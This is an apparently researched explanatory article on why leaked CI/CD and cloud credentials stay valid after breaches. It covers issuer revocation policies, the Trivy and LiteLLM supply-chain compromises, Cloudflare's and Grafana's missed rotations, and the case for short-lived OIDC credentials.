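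| Issuer | Response to a key exposed in public |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Revokes it automatically |
| Atlassian | Revokes it automatically after periodic scans |
| Anthropic | Deactivates it automatically and emails the user |
| Google Cloud (Liu and Martucci) | Disables service account keys automatically, unless the customer has opted out |
| Google, for Gemini | Blocks the key from the Gemini service by default |
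| AWS | Restricts what the key can do, leaves it active and notifies the owner |
| OpenAI | Advises owners to replace it themselves, with no mention of automatic cancellation |

The AI keys that Wiz found working were for OpenAI and Gemini. Wiz did not name Anthropic, which fits Anthropic's policy of deactivating exposed keys, but the leak may have contained fewer Anthropic keys. OpenAI may also cancel some leaked keys without saying so publicly.

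The Gemini keys are harder to explain, because Google had begun to block exposed keys by 12 December, according to a timeline from Truffle Security (2026). Google may not have known about the keys in this leak. GitHub (2025) had added Gemini keys to its scanner only that autumn. A Google key can also give access to several services, so one that Google has blocked from Gemini may still pass a check on another service.

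The cloud row in Wiz's table includes both Google Cloud, which disables exposed keys, and AWS, which keeps them active. Separate figures would show how much automatic revocation achieves, but Wiz did not publish them. The nearest available evidence is Truffle Security's finding that AWS keys leaked on GitHub, where AWS receives reports, were about four times as likely to be revoked as those leaked on GitLab or Bitbucket.

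Google's rule also leaves some leaked keys working. In autumn 2025, more than a year after it took effect, Google Cloud keys and MongoDB credentials were the most common working secrets in Truffle Security's scan of GitLab and Bitbucket. The rule covers newly detected keys, so it may have missed keys that leaked earlier or that Google never detected.

### Whether an issuer should cancel a key without asking

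One argument for automatic revocation is that owners often don't respond to warnings. In 42% of the leaked-key incidents Google examined for a report in early 2023, the owners did nothing after Google tried to contact them, according to Google Cloud's *Want your cloud to be more secure?*. In 2024, Google began disabling leaked keys by default.

AWS warns owners too, and many have ignored it for years. In August 2026, Truffle Security retested 10,616 AWS keys that it had found in public since 2022, and 88% still worked. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports that 929 of the working keys belonged to users whom AWS had already restricted. For 112 of them, AWS had used a version of the restrictions that it stopped applying in 2023, so the owners had left the keys active for about three years or longer after AWS flagged them. These figures cover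 only keys that still worked, so they don't show how many owners revoked a key as soon as AWS wrote to them.

Speed is another reason. Truffle Security estimates that strangers' scanners find a key on GitHub within about five minutes, before most owners would read an email about it. In a demonstration, the company used a script to revoke a GitHub token 12 seconds after publishing it. However, Aikido found that ordinary Google keys kept working for about 23 minutes after their owner deleted them, compared with about five seconds for service account keys.

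The main objection is that cancelling a key stops every program that uses it. A pipeline may fail, or a shop may be unable to take payments, and the owner may not know why. AWS gives this as its reason for leaving exposed keys active. It instead applies a policy that blocks certain actions a thief might use to run up charges. Its spokesperson Ryan Walsh told IT Brew (2024) that the policy "is not a security tool" and that denying every action would probably harm customers' live systems. Liu and Martucci concede the same risk for Google's customers and advise them to weigh it before deciding whether to opt out. GitHub automatically revokes its own tokens when they are published, but its *Secret scanning* (2024) suggests that a user who reports a leaked token by hand first consider replacing it, so that no workflow breaks.

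How often cancellation would do serious damage depends on which keys leaked. Truffle Security could read the previous month's bill for 1,059 of the AWS accounts behind its leaked keys. The median was three cents, and 50 accounts, about 5%, had spent more than $1,000. Most of the others were probably abandoned experiments, so revoking their keys would disturb nobody. Keys from a company's pipeline are much more likely to be in use, so the objection carries more weight after a CI breach than after an accidental leak in public code. But a thief can also do more with a pipeline key, and AWS's restrictions still allow a lot of harm. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* summarises the cloud economist Corey Quinn's argument that a thief with a restricted key could still run commands on a customer's machines and delete the logs that would reveal it.

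An owner can decide in advance to accept the interruption. The Ministry of Justice, which spent about four weeks replacing secrets after the CircleCI breach, now runs a program on one of its cloud platforms that disables an AWS key as soon as AWS reports it exposed. Google revokes its customers' exposed keys automatically unless they turn this off. Either way, the people who know what a key is used for have time to consider what would break before a leak happens.

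### Trust Wallet's key to the Chrome Web Store

The most expensive known result of the November leak was at Trust Wallet, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency, including a Chrome extension. It involved a credential that fits none of the named types in Wiz's table. The malware stole a GitHub token with administrative rights over Trust Wallet's account, along with the credentials that the company's pipeline used to publish new versions of the extension in the Chrome Web Store.

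With this access the attacker obtained the extension's source code and prepared an altered version that collected the data needed to empty users' wallets. On 8 December someone registered a web address to receive the data. On 24 December, a month after the main wave of the malware, the attacker used the store credentials to publish the altered version as an official update. Trust Wallet normally reviews each release before it goes out, but anyone with the store key could upload a version directly, and the store released it automatically once it passed Google's review.

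Users began losing money by the next day. Trust Wallet first put the loss at about $7 million, then raised it to about $8.5 million, taken from 2,520 wallet addresses. It promised to repay the victims. The company has "high confidence" that the theft was likely related to the November attack. Wiz's copy of the leak contains the credentials in question.

Trust Wallet has not explained why the store key still worked in late December. It may not have known that the key had leaked, or may have replaced more familiar secrets first. A team replacing its GitHub tokens and cloud keys can easily overlook a key used only to publish to an extension store, although this one let the attacker reach every user who installed the update. Replacing the GitHub token alone would not have helped once the attacker had copied the store key. If Trust Wallet had revoked the store key before 24 December, the attacker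 would still have had the source code but could not have used that key to publish the altered extension.

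## 2026: Trivy and LiteLLM, where an incomplete rotation let the attackers return

Aqua Security started replacing its secrets within days of a theft in February 2026, sooner than most owners did in the earlier breaches. The attackers returned in March anyway and used Aqua's software to collect secrets from other companies' pipelines.

Aqua makes Trivy, a free program that searches software for known security flaws. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 GitHub workflows run Trivy through an action called trivy-action. On 27 February an attacker exploited a Trivy workflow that had the same weakness that led to the theft of the SpotBugs maintainer's token. The attacker stole secrets including a token for aqua-bot, an account that Aqua's automated jobs used. At least 33 workflows relied on that token.

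The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and rotated its credentials. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes what followed:

| Date | What the attackers did | Access they used |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March, 17:43 UTC | Moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags to malicious code and released a malicious Trivy 0.69.4 | The aqua-bot account |
| 22 March, about 16:00 | Published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a library of software images | Docker Hub credentials |
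| 22 March, about 21:40 | Made internal Aqua repositories public | A service account |

The malicious action copied secrets from the runner's memory and files, then ran the normal scan, so the job appeared to succeed. The altered action was available for about 12 hours and Trivy 0.69.4 for about three. Unlike the tj-actions malware, this code encrypted the secrets so only the attackers could read them. Researchers therefore could not count or test them, and GitHub's scanners could not identify keys to report to issuers.

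### Why the order of revocation matters

Aqua said its rotation after 1 March "was not atomic", in a statement quoted by Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). In an atomic rotation, the owner revokes every affected secret at once, so that nobody can use an old secret to read a new one.

Replacement secrets must be stored where the pipeline can read them. Anyone who can add a workflow to a project can usually write one that sends the project's stored secrets elsewhere. An attacker whose stolen token allows this can take the current secrets and every replacement until someone revokes the token.

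Suppose an attacker has stolen three secrets from a project: an admin token that can add workflows, a token for publishing packages, and a cloud key. Only the admin token can read the project's store of secrets. The team rotates one secret a day, each time revoking the old one before storing the new one. The table shows which working secrets the attacker can hold under two different orders:

| When | Admin token rotated last | Admin token rotated first |
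|---|---|---|
| Before the rotation | All three old secrets | All three old secrets |
| After day one | Old admin token, new publishing token, old cloud key | Old publishing token, old cloud key |
| After day two | Old admin token, new publishing token, new cloud key | Old cloud key |
| After day three | New publishing token, new cloud key | None |

The team does the same work in both cases, but in the first it exposes two new secrets to the attacker. A researcher who tested the three original secrets on day four would find 0% still valid under either order. The test would miss the two new secrets because they leaked later and are not in the group.

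Rotating the admin token first works only if the team knows which secrets can read others. If the cloud key also opened a backup of the store, the attacker could use it on day two to read the new admin token, and then everything else. Revoking all three secrets before creating any replacement avoids this problem, even if the team doesn't know what each secret can reach.

The drawback is that jobs using the old credentials fail until the replacements are in place. One of Aqua's scheduled jobs failed six times in a row between 28 February and 1 March, which Proulx takes as a sign that someone had rotated the aqua-bot token and temporarily broken the jobs that used it. The interruption, which involved a single token, lasted up to 36 hours.

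### What Aqua confirmed and what CloudSEK inferred

Aqua has confirmed that its rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and that the attackers kept some access through still-valid credentials. Aqua is less definite about how they used that access. According to the security advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the rotation took a few days, and the attackers "could have" used a valid token to copy new secrets during that time.

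Revoking every known credential at the same moment would have kept the attackers out if Aqua's only mistake was the order in which it revoked them, but not if Aqua had overlooked a credential.

The public evidence doesn't show which fault mattered more. Proulx first reported that Aqua had never rotated the aqua-bot token, then corrected this when another researcher pointed out the failed jobs. But the attackers were using the aqua-bot account on 19 March, about three weeks after the rotation. They may have read the replacement token, or the account may have had another token that Aqua missed. How they got back in was still unresolved when Proulx wrote on 20 March.

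CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) offers some evidence that the rotation missed a credential. CloudSEK, a threat intelligence vendor, interprets Aqua's chronology to mean that activity continued after 1 March through a different user and token, and that the same token reappeared on 19 March. It estimates that an automation token stayed usable for about 20 days after the rotation, but labels this its own reconstruction. The 19 March attack came 20 days after the theft and 18 days after Aqua's disclosure, so CloudSEK may have counted from the theft rather than the rotation.

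Even a precise figure would describe only one token. Aqua does not appear to have published how many credentials it rotated or missed, so nobody can calculate what share stayed valid.

Legit Security's *The Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* reports that the service account the attackers used on 22 March had access to two of Aqua's GitHub organisations. According to CloudSEK, nobody had previously considered the account compromised. The Docker Hub credentials may have leaked only on 19 March, since Proulx lists a Docker Hub token among the secrets that the malicious build could read. If so, they still worked three days after the theft, while Aqua was already responding to an attack. The build could also read the key that Aqua had used to sign Linux packages since 2019, and Aqua had not replaced it when Proulx wrote.

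The project later reset all its credentials, and itaysk (2026) told users in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* that "all previously issued credentials are no longer valid".

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface. According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*, its pipeline ran Trivy as a security check without pinning it to a specific version. The project believes that a compromised copy of Trivy ran during a scan and read the job's environment variables, which included credentials for publishing releases.

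On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, where they stayed for about 40 minutes. One of them ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Both collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets.

The upload came four days and 17 hours after the first malicious activity at Trivy. If the attackers stole LiteLLM's PyPI token through Trivy, they used it within that interval, but nobody has published which job leaked the token or when. CloudSEK therefore warns against treating the interval as the time the token stayed valid after its theft. LiteLLM says it deleted or rotated all affected and adjacent keys within three days of starting its response.

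Attackers used the stolen secrets to compromise other projects. Checkmarx, a security company, said attackers used credentials taken through Trivy to get into its GitHub repositories and publish malicious software (The Hacker News, 2026). According to SecurityWeek, the LiteLLM malware exposed a PyPI token belonging to Telnyx, a communications company, and attackers used the token to add malware to Telnyx's packages.

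### The archive of August 2026

For almost five months, there was no public account of how much the malware had collected. On 11 August, CloudSEK announced that it had data linked to more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 pipelines. The next day, Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) described a 153 GB archive of 433,909 files. Hudson Rock, which also sells threat intelligence, linked 118,829 runner dumps (copies of what a runner held during a job) to 2,488 corporate domains.

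The 434,000 figure is a count of files. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that one file corresponds roughly to one run of a job, and that it had not removed duplicates. A pipeline that ran 50 times could appear 50 times with the same secrets. Hudson Rock's figures average about 48 dumps per domain, so there may be far fewer different secrets than the number of files suggests.

Counts of organisations also differ. *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026) analyses the list CloudSEK published. *The Credentials Were Rotated. They Still Worked* (Cardiet, 2026) reports a similar count by the security company SOCRadar.

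| Source of the count | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| CloudSEK | Potentially exposed organisations | More than 2,500 |
| Hudson Rock | Corporate domains linked to runner dumps | 2,488 |
| SOCRadar | Organisation records | 2,188 |
| Kurmi | Organisations on CloudSEK's published list | 2,186 |

None of these figures is a count of confirmed victims. CloudSEK wrote that its figures "describe reconstructed exposure" and do not prove that attackers compromised every listed organisation or stole every credential. Kurmi, whose company StepSecurity sells protection for pipelines, nevertheless calls the listed organisations victims. Cardiet's employer, Vectra AI, is on the list. The company says a malicious Trivy action ran in a limited set of its workflows and exposed build information and short-lived credentials. It says it rotated the relevant credentials within hours.

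The total of 78,330 secrets should also be treated with caution. Kurmi describes them as distinct, but CloudSEK says the secrets field in a sample of 35 organisations adds up exposures and does not count unique or confirmed stolen credentials. Even if someone had tested every secret, dividing the number that still worked by 78,330 would therefore not give a reliable estimate of the share still valid.

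Kurmi's breakdown by type gives some idea of which secrets could have lasted until August:

| Type of secret | Organisations affected |
|---|---|
| JWTs (signed access tokens) | 999 |
| Private keys | 480 |
| AWS access keys | 320 |
| GitLab personal access tokens | 308 |
| GitHub personal access tokens | 183 |
| OpenAI keys | 157 |

JWTs usually have an expiry date, so most of those in the archive had probably expired long before August. The private keys, AWS keys and OpenAI keys were more likely to still be valid, because they generally don't expire.

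GitHub could do less to help than in November 2025, because nearly half the organisations on CloudSEK's list ran their pipelines on GitLab and only 28% ran them on GitHub Actions. The archive was also privately held, so an issuer could check the keys only if someone with a copy shared them.

SOCRadar found that collection of the data in the archive began on 19 March, days before the malicious LiteLLM releases. Of its 2,188 records, 2,085 (95%) show collection before 24 March, which suggests Trivy was the main source. Hudson Rock instead attributed the leak mainly to LiteLLM and advised owners to review their logs from 24 March. An owner who followed that advice could miss five days of activity, and one who rotated only the secrets on machines with LiteLLM could leave many others valid.

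### Owners whom nobody can warn

An organisation can look up its domain in CloudSEK's list, or ask Hudson Rock for details of its leaked data. But Hudson Rock says that a vast number of the files contain secrets and nothing that identifies their owner. A pipeline may hold a database password and a cloud key without any company email address, domain or server name, so a researcher who finds them does not know whom to contact.

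Files that do contain a name can be misleading. In one case the person who changed the code had a SiriusXM email address, but the server names showed that the pipeline belonged to AdsWizz, a SiriusXM subsidiary. CloudSEK assigns its highest confidence only if an organisation's own domain appears in the captured data. It runs two separate ownership checks and withholds a report if they disagree. This protects companies from false alarms, but some real owners will not receive a report.

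If each runner dump is one file, Hudson Rock linked 27% of the archive's files to a domain. The other 73% is an upper limit on the share of files holding secrets whose owners cannot be warned, since some of those files may hold nothing sensitive and others may come from the same pipelines as the identified files.

Issuers could reach some of these owners. AWS, for example, could email the owners of its keys, as it did after the CircleCI breach. The owner of a database password is harder to reach, because the file may not show which company runs the database. Hudson Rock and CloudSEK have not said whether they gave issuers the keys they could not trace to an owner.

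Untraceable secrets are likely to stay valid longer than the rest if nobody warns their owners. Some owners will have revoked them in March, because Aqua told everyone who had run the malicious versions to replace every secret those versions could have accessed. Others may have searched for their domain in August, found nothing and concluded they were safe. Cardiet advises owners to check their own pipeline records instead.

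### One permitted test, five months later

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont published the only known test of whether secrets from the archive still worked. An organisation named in the archive told him that it had rotated everything. Its disclosure policy allowed outsiders to test credentials, so he tried those in the archive and reported on 12 August that they still worked. The malware had collected them between 19 and 24 March, at least 141 days earlier.

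Brinqa, which sells software for managing security risks, adds that this was one of the largest affected companies and that almost all the credentials worked. It doesn't give their number or type, so "almost all" could mean nine out of ten cloud keys or several hundred secrets of every kind. There is no usable percentage even for this one company.

The company may have believed what it told Beaumont. It could have created new secrets and installed them everywhere without revoking the old ones, or closed the task when its teams reported they had finished. Either way, the stolen credentials would still have worked, and testing them would have revealed the mistake.

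One organisation cannot show how common this is. If only 5% of the organisations had left their credentials working, even a random choice would find one of them one time in 20. Beaumont also could not choose freely, because he needed a company whose policy permitted the test. A researcher who finds that every credential no longer works also has less reason to write about it.

Cardiet wrote on 2 September that she had seen no other public test, and nobody appears to have published a systematic one by early December 2026. Hudson Rock describes secrets in the archive as "active" but doesn't say that it tested them. SecurityWeek, citing Wiz, reports that the attackers used TruffleHog to check whether stolen AWS keys, Azure secrets and other tokens worked, and began exploring the victims' systems within 24 hours of finding ones that did. The attackers may therefore have the best data on how many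 secrets were valid in March.

### Misuse after March

On 2 July the FBI warned that criminals linked to the campaign would probably use stolen credentials long after the attack. The Hacker News reported that it advised organisations to rotate every pipeline secret, publishing token and cloud credential the attackers could have accessed. The advice came more than three months after the theft, so the FBI evidently thought some owners had not finished rotating theirs.

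The confirmed cases show that some stolen credentials worked, but most give little evidence of how long they stayed valid. Checkmarx lost control of some of its software by 23 March, four days after the attack on Trivy. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack led to the compromise of a European Commission AWS account and the theft of about 92 GB of compressed data. The AI recruiting company Mercor said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it and that it had contained unauthorised activity. The best evidence that some credentials stayed valid for longer is the campaign Wiz tracked from September 2026, in which some of the GitHub tokens came from the Trivy breach.

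Sources disagree about how many criminals have the archive. Alon Gal of Hudson Rock said in August that it was not circulating widely, while Beaumont wrote that terabytes of credentials were circulating online. SOCRadar saw a seller on Telegram offering more than 150 GB of data from the campaign, and took the seller to be one person with a copy. Wider circulation would put the keys that are still valid at greater risk, but would not change how many there are.

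### The key that LiteLLM meant to revoke

LiteLLM was compromised again in October, this time through a secret that leaked after its March clean-up. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), an account by the project's own staff, traces the compromise to a configuration file that someone published on GitHub on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team quickly noticed the mistake, removed the file from the project's visible history and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

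An unidentified attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after it leaked. The tool held a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full access to every repository. The attacker used that token to add workflows that copied the secrets available to LiteLLM's pipelines, and obtained two engineers' tokens. This method makes gradual rotation dangerous, because the attacker could have collected any replacement secret the team stored while the owner's token still worked.

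LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a device in its office, to approve each release. A few days before the attack, it relaxed that rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. On 21 October the attacker used the owner's token to disable a repository's protections, then started a malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The release stayed on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Downloads overstate the number of affected organisations, since one pipeline can fetch a package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they could use. Rotating secrets the next morning would have been too late to prevent that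 first attempt.

LiteLLM cut off access without first trying to work out which credentials were safe. It removed every member of its GitHub organisation except one trusted account and began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier.

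## Why rotation fails across thousands of pipelines, and what expiring credentials change

After attackers compromised LiteLLM for a second time, in October 2026, the project began revoking every token without first trying to work out which ones were safe. Most companies try to replace only the secrets they think a thief has. Take a cloud key that a pipeline uses to upload new releases. To put that one key out of a thief's reach, its owners have to do eight things:

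1. Learn of the breach.
2. List the secrets that the affected pipelines could reach.
3. Find the person or team that owns the key.
4. Find every system that uses it.
5. Issue a new key with the right permissions.
6. Deploy the new key to all of those systems.
7. Revoke the old key.
8. Confirm that the issuer rejects it.

A mistake at almost any point in rotation can leave the old key working, and a mistake in deployment can also take down a live service. Companies have published accounts of making most of these mistakes.

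### Learning of the breach and listing what leaked

The owner of a secret often depends on someone else to report that it has leaked. Okta runs login systems for other companies. On 2 October 2023 the security company BeyondTrust warned Okta of a compromise, but an intruder still had access to Okta's support system afterward. On 18 October the intruder used a token taken from Okta to enter Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites. Cloudflare says it detected the activity itself, more than 24 hours before Okta notified it. A customer that relied on Okta's notice would have started responding at least 17 days after BeyondTrust's warning.

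Grafana Labs detected a theft on the day it happened but failed to rotate one exposed token. In May 2026, attackers put malware into packages from TanStack, which publishes JavaScript libraries, and the malware ran in Grafana's pipelines. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) puts the first malicious run at 19:21 UTC on 11 May. The company rotated every credential it believed was exposed, but an earlier Grafana Labs statement (2026) explained that its staff had wrongly judged one compromised workflow to be unaffected.

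The attackers first used Grafana Labs' delivery bot to change code on 14 May, 60 hours after the theft, and began copying repositories six hours later. They took all of the repositories and demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay.

Grafana Labs' first, narrower rotation had left the attackers with a working token for five days, so its second was much broader. The company confirmed the compromise at 17:39 on 16 May and had suspended every GitHub application by 21:10, before it knew how the attackers had got in. About 30 hours after confirming the compromise, it had rotated or suspended every credential they might have reached. The broader rotation also disrupted development, because the company froze all non-critical code changes on 18 May and began lifting the freeze only on 26 May.

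### GitHub's nine-month search for owners

The best-documented clean-up is GitHub's own. The secrets had accumulated inside the company over many years, so staff were not under pressure from a known theft. A trial of GitHub's new scanner found more than 20,000 secrets in over 15,000 repositories. Five repositories accounted for about 18,000 of the alerts, and every secret in those five was inactive. They were deactivated credentials, test data and realistic fakes, many of which GitHub had created to test the scanner. Staff closed those alerts within days.

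More than 2,000 alerts remained, and the whole project took nine months. For each alert, somebody had to work out whether the secret was live, what it opened, who could replace it and whether anyone already had. Some secrets were outside the code, in support tickets where customers had pasted tokens and in bug reports from outside researchers. Staff had to remove the secret from each request before passing it on, to avoid spreading the secrets further.

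The hard part was finding each secret's owner. GitHub could look up who had created one of its own tokens, when, and with what permissions. For a secret from another issuer, the obvious person to ask was the owner of the repository that contained it, but many repositories had no clear owner. In a separate account, GitHub reports that this was true of the vast majority of the more than 11,000 active repositories in its main internal organisation in early 2025. A catalogue of live services identified the owners of about 1,500. For the others, staff read the history of changes, asked on Slack or guessed from the repository's name. They could technically have rotated a secret without finding its owner, but GitHub calls this "risky and often disruptive".

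GitHub then required every repository to have a service, a team or a person listed as its owner. It gave staff 30 days to respond and archived the repositories nobody claimed, which made them read-only and stopped their workflows. In under 45 days it had archived about 8,000 repositories, including one-person prototypes from 2008, and about 3,000 active ones remained, each with an owner. Archiving is reversible, but it still stopped a monitoring tool from filing reports in one of the archived repositories, which set off an alarm to the team responsible.

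After a breach, a company might take less than nine months, because it would put more people on the job and tolerate more disruption. It might also take longer, because GitHub had built the scanner and issued many of the tokens, and few companies have either advantage. The 45 days may be the more useful figure, because an organisation can do that part of the work before anything leaks.

### Cloudflare's four "unused" credentials

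After the Okta breach, Cloudflare meant to rotate every leaked credential. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that it missed four "out of thousands" (one service token and three service accounts) because staff mistakenly believed they were unused. If they had been unused, staff could have revoked all four immediately without breaking anything.

The token gave remote access to the system that held Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. One of the accounts had administrative rights over the bug tracker, another could read source code, and the last opened an AWS environment that held no customer data. The intruder began trying them 27 days after the Okta compromise:

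| Date in November 2023 | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 14 | Probed Cloudflare's systems and entered the AWS environment |
| 15 | Entered the wiki and bug tracker, then searched for words such as "secret" and "token" |
| 16 | Created a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's |
| 22 | Installed remote-control software and reached the source code |
| 22 to 23 | Viewed 120 repositories and packed 76 of them for download |

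The intruder read tickets about secret rotation and others about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. On 23 November an automated alert reached the security team, which shut down the abused service account 35 minutes later. The intruder's last known activity was the next morning. By then, rotating the four credentials would not have been enough, because the intruder had created the extra user account to keep access if Cloudflare removed the stolen one.

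Cloudflare found no access to customer data or to its global network, but it still treated the intrusion as a state's attempt to gain lasting access. From 27 November to 5 January, it redirected a large part of its technical staff to rotate every production credential, more than 5,000 of them, and to examine 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder. These 5,000 are a different group from the credentials that leaked through Okta, so the share that Cloudflare originally missed is not four in 5,000.

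A record of when each credential was last used would help a team avoid this mistake. Cloudflare once tried to add one to a product that issues service tokens, so that administrators could safely delete unused tokens. Cloudflare reports that the release accidentally overwrote other token data, which invalidated the affected accounts' tokens. Cloudflare used two of these accounts to run parts of its own business, and several of its services began to fail.

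### Issuing, deploying and revoking the key

Once a team knows who owns a key and what uses it, the team needs to create a replacement with suitable permissions. The Hacker News (2024) names unclear permissions as a major reason rotation takes so long. If nobody recorded what permissions the old key needed, an engineer must investigate or guess. A new key with too few permissions stops the pipeline, while one with too many gives anyone who steals it more access than the old key did.

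The new key then has to replace the old one everywhere it is stored. Many companies keep secrets in vaults, encrypted stores that programs read from. Dwayne McDaniel of GitGuardian said in an SE Radio interview, *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management*, that companies now have so many vaults that they struggle to be sure they have rotated a secret correctly in all of them.

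Even a single, well-rehearsed rotation can go wrong. Cloudflare regularly replaces the credentials that its R2 storage service uses to reach the stored data. Jones, in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, gives the times of a rotation that failed:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:49 | The team created new credentials and kept the old ones active |
| 20:19 | It installed the new ones in a development copy of the service by mistake |
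| 20:37 | It deleted the old credentials |
| 21:38 | Errors began |
| 22:30 | It installed another new set, again in the development copy |
| 22:36 | It discovered the mistake |
| 22:45 | It installed the credentials in the live service, which recovered |

Someone had left an option out of two commands, so they applied to the development copy. For 67 minutes, all writes to R2 and about 35% of reads failed, but Cloudflare lost no data.

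The errors began an hour after the deletion because the deletion took time to spread through the storage system. During that hour, the live service kept logging in with credentials that the team believed it had removed. A thief with a copy could probably have done the same. To confirm a revocation, an owner may therefore have to repeat the validity check until the issuer rejects the key.

Cloudflare now requires staff to see the new credential in the storage system's logs before they delete the old one. This prevents an outage, but it doesn't test whether the old credential still works. Grafana Labs did test this after an earlier incident in which an attacker exploited a vulnerable workflow. According to its *Grafana security update*, the company rotated the exposed tokens, then used manual checks and TruffleHog to verify that all of them were invalid. But a team can test only the secrets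 it knows about, so it will miss a token from a workflow it wrongly judged unaffected.

### The chance of missing none

Suppose a company has to replace n secrets and successfully replaces each one with probability p. If success with one secret tells us nothing about success with another, then:

Average number missed = n × (1 − p)

Chance of missing none = pⁿ

With p = 0.999, meaning that the company fails with one secret in a thousand, the results are:

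| Secrets to replace | Missed on average | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.7% |

A company with 5,000 secrets could therefore report replacing 99.9% of them and still almost certainly have left a thief at least one. To have an even chance of replacing them all, it could miss no more than about one secret in 7,200, and for a 95% chance, about one in 97,000. No manual process is likely to be that reliable.

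The assumption of independence is doubtful, because one error often affects several secrets. Cloudflare missed four credentials, all because of the same mistaken belief. Suppose the 5,000 secrets came in 1,000 batches of five, and the company either replaced or missed each batch as a whole. It would still miss five secrets on average, but its chance of missing none would rise from 0.7% to 37%, the same as for 1,000 separate secrets. When it did miss some, it would miss about eight on average. Real errors probably fall between these cases, so 0.7% is better read as an illustration than as an estimate for any particular company.

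The calculation also treats all secrets alike. Many missed secrets would open only a test system or an abandoned account, and a company could miss five of those without harm. But Grafana Labs missed a single token, and attackers copied every repository. Attackers can easily find the valuable secrets because they can run the same scanners as the defenders.

### Why teams postpone rotation

Few organisations get much practice at replacing secrets. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that only 8% of organisations rotate more than three-quarters of their machine credentials every 90 days. The survey covered more than 500 security professionals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. About 85% of the respondents were in the United States.

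SANS's headline conclusion from this is that 92% of organisations fail to rotate the majority of them, which does not follow, because an organisation that rotates 60% has rotated a majority. The better figure for that claim is the 59% that rotate fewer than half each quarter (Greene, 2026, *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*). Another 15% don't know their rate. If these groups don't overlap, about 18% of organisations rotate between half and three-quarters. Vendors sponsored the survey, although SANS says they had no role in its design or analysis.

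ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports SANS's explanation that teams fear a changed credential will break a service account and cause downtime. SANS's summaries give no percentage for this reason, so it may be the institute's interpretation rather than something respondents said. The survey is also about routine rotation, and teams may act differently when they know a key has been stolen. GitGuardian (2026) says some keys from 2022 still worked in 2026 because security teams lack the governance to fix leaks in a repeatable way, though it sells software for that purpose. The two explanations fit together, since a team that doesn't know what depends on a key has good reason to fear revoking it.

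Cloudflare has experienced both kinds of failure. The botched rotation of March 2025 disrupted its storage service for 67 minutes. After it failed to rotate four credentials in 2023, a large part of its technical staff spent more than five weeks dealing with the consequences. One company's experience proves little about the typical case, but it gives an idea of how much disruption a botched or missed rotation can cause.

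A team that wants to weigh the two can compare expected costs. Rotating is worthwhile when:

(chance of misuse × cost of an intrusion) > (chance of an outage × cost of an outage)

Suppose an intrusion would cost 100 times as much as an outage, and rotating a key has a 1 in 20 chance of causing an outage. Rotation is then worthwhile if the chance of someone misusing the old key is above 1 in 2,000. After a known theft, the chance is almost certainly higher. For a key that has never leaked, it may be lower, so a team may be acting sensibly if it postpones a routine rotation to a quieter week.

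An engineer who breaks a live service while rotating a key hears about it within the hour, but one who leaves a stolen key active may never learn whether anyone used it.

Engineers can reduce the risk of an outage by letting both the old and new keys work for a while, as the R2 team did for 48 minutes. This overlap has almost no downside in a planned rotation. After a theft, though, the thief can use the old key throughout the overlap and may use it to read the new one, as may have happened to Aqua.

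### Replacing the stored key with an identity

A company can avoid most of this work if its pipelines hold no long-lived keys. The usual method is OIDC federation, named after the login standard OpenID Connect. The pipeline proves to a cloud service which pipeline it is and gets a temporary credential in return. McCune, Art and DePinto, in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of DevSecOps study*, outline the exchange, which works as follows:

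1. When a job runs, the CI platform gives it a signed token that states its identity, such as the repository and branch it is running for.
2. The job sends this token to the cloud service and asks for a credential.
3. The cloud service checks the platform's signature. It then compares the stated identity with a rule that the owner of the cloud account wrote in advance, for example that only release jobs from one repository may upload files.
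4. If the identity satisfies the rule, the service returns a credential that works for a few hours at most.

With expiring credentials, the key in the opening example would no longer exist. The company would not have to find every copy after a breach, and a copy in an old log or a forgotten repository would be useless by the next day. After the tj-actions attack, 77% of the leaked secrets expired without anyone having to act, though these were GitHub's own job tokens rather than cloud credentials.

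Expiry also improves the odds in the calculation above. If 4,500 of the company's 5,000 secrets were short-lived, it would have only 500 to replace by hand. At the same 99.9% success rate, its chance of replacing them all would rise from 0.7% to 61%. Getting the same result with all 5,000 would mean cutting the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, which is probably much harder.

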